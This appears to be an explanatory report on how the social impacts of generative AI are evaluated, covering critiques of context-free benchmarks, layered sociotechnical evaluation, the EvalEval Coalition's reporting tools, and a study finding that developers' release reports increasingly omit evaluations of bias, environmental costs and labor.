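A test might fail to predict harm because its designers never settled what they were measuring. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research and her coauthors make this argument in *Position*. One of them, Su Lin Blodgett, also worked on Solaiman et al.'s framework. Wallach and her coauthors want evaluators to define a broad concept explicitly before building a test for it. To measure demeaning text, for instance, evaluators would choose which social groups to cover and list specific patterns, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. They would then decide who should count the patterns and how.

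Wallach and coauthors criticize two popular stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for going straight from a loose definition of a stereotype to a test. The crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of a stereotype, and could disagree about whether a true generalization counts as one. A clear definition would also let people without technical training object to it. Someone with a disability, for example, might point out that it omits calling disabled people "inspirational."

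Better definitions would improve many of the tests in the framework, but evaluators would still need to account for context. Wallach and coauthors themselves say that evaluators must recheck a test's validity whenever they use the test in a new setting.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), arguing that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer a question about safety by looking at a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link. The email can be an ordinary message about a deadline. The harm is in the linked web page, which isn't part of the model's input, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

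Their argument is mostly about deliberate misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to bias and toxicity. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is a problem however it is used. They first included nonconsensual intimate images too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person in the image consented. In a reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its use, so blanket rules are unhelpful.

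These critics object to context-free testing in general and are not writing about Solaiman et al. in particular. Solaiman et al. accept part of the objection. They say that tests without context give only narrow insights and that the potential for harm depends on how people deploy a system. But they defend such tests as a way to find patterns that are "inadmissible in any context."

This is a good defense of using the tests to rule a system out. An evaluator doesn't need to know who an image generator's customers are to reject it for producing sexual images of children. But a good result gives much less reassurance, since a model can pass the standard tests and still do harm in a setting nobody tried. The defense also doesn't justify ranking models by small differences in their bias scores, the use for which Lum and colleagues found the standard tests least useful.

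The objection barely applies to the categories that cover harms from building a system, such as carbon emissions from training and low pay for data labelers. These harms have already happened, so evaluators don't need a test to predict them.

### What studies of human interaction add

Evaluators can study people using a system, which falls between testing a model alone and tracking a whole society. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) presents a framework developed at Google DeepMind with three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a system makes false statements, a human-interaction study examines whether people believe them, and research on systemic impact examines whether public knowledge or trust in the media suffers.

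Solaiman et al.'s framework has no separate middle layer and covers that layer's topics in its societal half. Its treatment of overreliance shows how this can be a problem. Solaiman and colleagues describe how people trust AI too much, especially when its answers sound authoritative or time is short. But for text, the main test they suggest is whether a model declines questions that contain a false premise, which measures the model's behavior rather than how much people trust it. An experiment could instead give volunteers a mixture of correct and incorrect answers and record how often they accept the incorrect ones. Varying the tone of the answers or the time allowed could then show what makes people overtrust the system.

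Researchers can run such an experiment before release, and its results apply to a particular system, unlike national employment figures. It can also show how harm occurs. Weidinger and colleagues cite research in which people believed false information more readily in video than in text. Counting false statements would not reveal that difference.

Few such studies existed when Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the field in October 2023. Most evaluations tested capabilities, and three-quarters examined only text. Even in the better-covered areas, the evaluations were narrow. Of 83 evaluations of representational harm, 17% concerned the association between gender and occupation, which Lum and colleagues also studied later.

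Experiments with volunteers can miss effects too, because some build up over months of use and others appear only when millions of people use the same system. An experiment might show that a chatbot helps new programmers finish their work faster, but it couldn't show whether employers will respond by hiring more or fewer of them.

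## Who has used the framework, and what did they find?

Several of the framework's authors now work together in the EvalEval Coalition, short for "evaluating evaluations." Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds open language models, host the group. According to EvalEval's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations*, it includes more than 500 people. The coalition has used the framework's categories in a large study of what developers and outsiders report about social impact. It has also built tools that standardize how people record evaluation results.

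### The coalition and its tools

The coalition came out of a workshop at NeurIPS on December 15, 2024. Ghosh and Gohar organized it with colleagues including Solaiman, Talat and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, another of the framework's authors. The workshop's web page, EvalEval's *Evaluating Evaluations* (2024), listed aims including removing barriers to social impact evaluation and creating a standard way to document it. Afterwards, EvalEval's *Next Steps* announced the coalition and a plan to release more evaluations openly, especially for audio and video.

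That plan overlaps with one in the 2023 preprint, where Solaiman et al. said they were building a repository to which researchers could contribute existing evaluations in each category. It is only partly clear what happened to the repository. According to EvalEval, the team crowdsourced evaluations and used them in the second edition of the paper. An online demo, *Social Impact Measurement*, is the closest match to the promised repository. It lists measurement techniques under the framework's headings and has fields for each technique's method, dataset and metrics. But the coalition still listed open-sourcing evaluations as a future goal after the 2024 workshop, so the repository was probably unfinished then.

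Every Eval Ever, the database that the coalition launched in February 2026, stores test results in a common format, which makes it easier to see why two results differ. For example, people had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for the same Meta model on MMLU, a popular exam-style benchmark, because they had run the test with different software. The record format in *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) includes who ran a test, on which model and with what settings. The database covers more than 22,000 models and 2,200 benchmarks, although IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that coverage is strongest for text.

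A companion tool, Evaluation Cards, displays these results along with information about each benchmark, and flags what is missing. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found that 96.5% of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers had no other party's result to check it against.

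These tools can help someone interpret a bias score, but they contain no instruction to test for bias. Evaluation Cards sorts benchmarks into 18 categories derived from another taxonomy, not into the framework's seven. Both tools center on benchmark scores, so they suit toxicity tests much better than information about what a developer pays its data labelers.

### What developers and outsiders report

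The coalition applied the seven base-system categories in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which it posted in November 2025 and published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. Reuel and colleagues examined the reports that developers released with 186 models, along with 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties. The searches ended in October 2025, so the study does not cover 2026 system cards (the reports developers publish with new models).

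The researchers chose this taxonomy after rejecting AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, as too detailed, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on what they disclose, as too general. They also rejected Weidinger et al.'s framework as limited to model behavior, even though it includes layers on human interaction and systemic impact.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored each source from 0 to 3 in each category:

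| Score | What the source contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation |
| 1 | A vague mention, such as "our model can exhibit bias" |
| 2 | A concrete result, but little about the method |
| 3 | Enough detail for readers to understand the evaluation and put it in context |

For environmental and financial costs, a source could also receive a 1 for giving technical details, such as chip type and training time, that let readers estimate the cost. When two volunteers independently scored the same item, they agreed 85% of the time, so the scoring was fairly consistent.

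Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77 and third-party reporting averaged 2.64. Many release reports had no evaluation at all in a given category:

| Category | Release reports with no evaluation | Third-party entries |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 386 |
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 465 |
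| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labor | 92% | 0 |

An entry is one source's result for one model in one category, so a single leaderboard can supply many entries. About half of all third-party entries concern sensitive content. Third parties have much more trouble evaluating costs. Their entries on the financial costs of Google's and Anthropic's models averaged only 1.0. There were no third-party entries on labor, and only 15 of the 186 release reports contained anything about it.

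Scores also varied by developer. Google's release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven categories, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. The reports for all three of xAI's models scored zero in every category. Reports from Hugging Face, where Solaiman and several of the study's other authors work, averaged 0.43.

### Changes over time

Reporting on environmental costs and bias has declined. These averages combine the study's quarterly figures for release reports, weighted by the number of models:

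| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 |

Part of the decline could come from new developers publishing less than older ones. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. For instance, Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic.

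Reporting partly recovered in the third quarter of 2025. The average across all seven categories rose from 0.28 to 0.66, and the average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, its highest since early 2023. But only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a few thorough reports could account for much of the increase. Environmental reporting continued to fall, from 0.27 to 0.18.

Developers sometimes publish more evaluation results after a model's release. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and the model's fairness results appeared a year and a half later, after many customers had already chosen a model.

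### Why developers report so little

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025 to help explain these figures. They describe the ten as representatives of model developers, but their list includes two people at universities and one at a civil society organization. They recruited participants through professional contacts and then referrals. Seven were in the United States and none were in Asia, so the interviews are more useful for suggesting explanations than for showing how common each one is.

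Interviewees repeatedly mentioned commercial incentives. One company employee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another interviewee said businesses worry that toxic outputs can damage their reputation, and already treat toxicity as a corporate risk. They see less such risk in bias or disparate performance. This fits the figures, in which developers neglect sensitive content less than any other category.

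An employee at one company said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Someone at another company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

Other interviewees described practical obstacles, including too few staff and a lack of good tests. Reuel and colleagues think this largely explains the gaps in privacy and labor reporting, where reliable methods are scarce. It is a weaker excuse for the gap in environmental reporting, since developers used to report environmental impacts more often and in more detail.

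### How far to trust the comparison

The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how much better third parties score. Judging by its counts, the study scored every release report in all seven categories, with a zero for each category the report didn't mention, but scored third-party sources only in the categories they covered. If it had also given third-party sources zeros for the categories they didn't cover, the labor category would contain hundreds of third-party entries instead of none.

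Suppose a developer and a university team each publish an equally thorough bias test and nothing else. The developer gets a 3 for bias and a 0 for each of the other six categories, for an average of 0.43, while the university team gets an average of 3.

The 0.77 average also appears to include later reports by developers, which tend to be more detailed. Release reports alone average about 0.56, or about 1.7 if only the categories each report addresses are counted. Third parties still score higher than the 1.7, but the gap shrinks from about 1.9 points to 0.9.

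Counting missing information as zero is reasonable for judging what a customer can learn from a developer's report, but not for comparing how carefully the two groups describe the tests they do publish.

The selection of sources also favored third parties. The researchers searched for papers with phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on bias" and kept only peer-reviewed ones. These papers are likely to be about the category they were searched for, and reviewers will have expected them to explain their methods. A release report, by contrast, has to cover everything about a model and may give bias only a paragraph.

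A statistical analysis that adjusted for factors such as year and type of organization still found that developers reported in less detail, but it used the same scores, so it doesn't remove these problems. The main text reports this result for all seven categories, but the appendix supports it for only six. For the seventh, labor, the estimate is close to zero and very uncertain, as one would expect with no third-party entries to compare.

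Reuel and colleagues scored how detailed the reporting was and acknowledge that they did not assess whether the methods were sound, so a high score also doesn't mean the test was good. A developer could earn a 3 by fully describing a test on StereoSet, one of the stereotype benchmarks that Wallach and her coauthors criticize for lacking a clear definition. Another developer could run a better test, keep the results private and get a 0. The declining scores therefore show that developers are publishing less, but not necessarily that they are testing less.

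The researchers left out the half of the framework that covers effects on society because those effects depend on how people deploy a model. So a developer that published a careful study of how its chatbot affects users' trust would get no credit for it.

None of this undermines the finding that most release reports have no evaluation in most categories. It also doesn't affect the decline over time, because the researchers scored early and recent release reports the same way.

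### Use beyond the framework's authors

The study shows that a team can sort hundreds of sources into the seven categories with reasonable agreement, but at least four members of that team had helped write the framework: Solaiman, Talat, Jernite and Usman Gohar.

An organization counts as a user of the framework only if it chooses its tests, or organizes its reports, by the framework's categories. Citation alone doesn't show use, since a researcher or government office might cite the framework as one of many lists of AI harms without evaluating a system with it.

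The coalition has contacts in government. Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority was on a panel at the 2024 workshop, according to slides from EvalEval. Reuel, Chim and colleagues mention ongoing engagement with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute about Evaluation Cards, a reporting tool. Neither example amounts to adopting the framework.

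Some indirect evidence suggests that developers did not widely adopt the framework. A system card that covers bias and toxicity doesn't show that the developer used the framework, because the framework drew on tests that were already popular. But broad adoption should have led to fuller reports across the seven categories after the preprint appeared in June 2023. In the study's data, the average score instead fell from about 0.74 for the 42 models released up to that month to 0.51 for the 144 released afterwards. The score for labor, the category developers would be least likely to add without a prompt, fell from 0.29 to 0.08.

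These averages make it unlikely that the seven categories were widely used as a reporting template. Some developers may still have used the framework internally, and reporting might have fallen further without it. In the interviews, more than two years after the preprint, an employee at a company that evaluates models was still asking for a "good, high quality framework" and automated tools to go with it.
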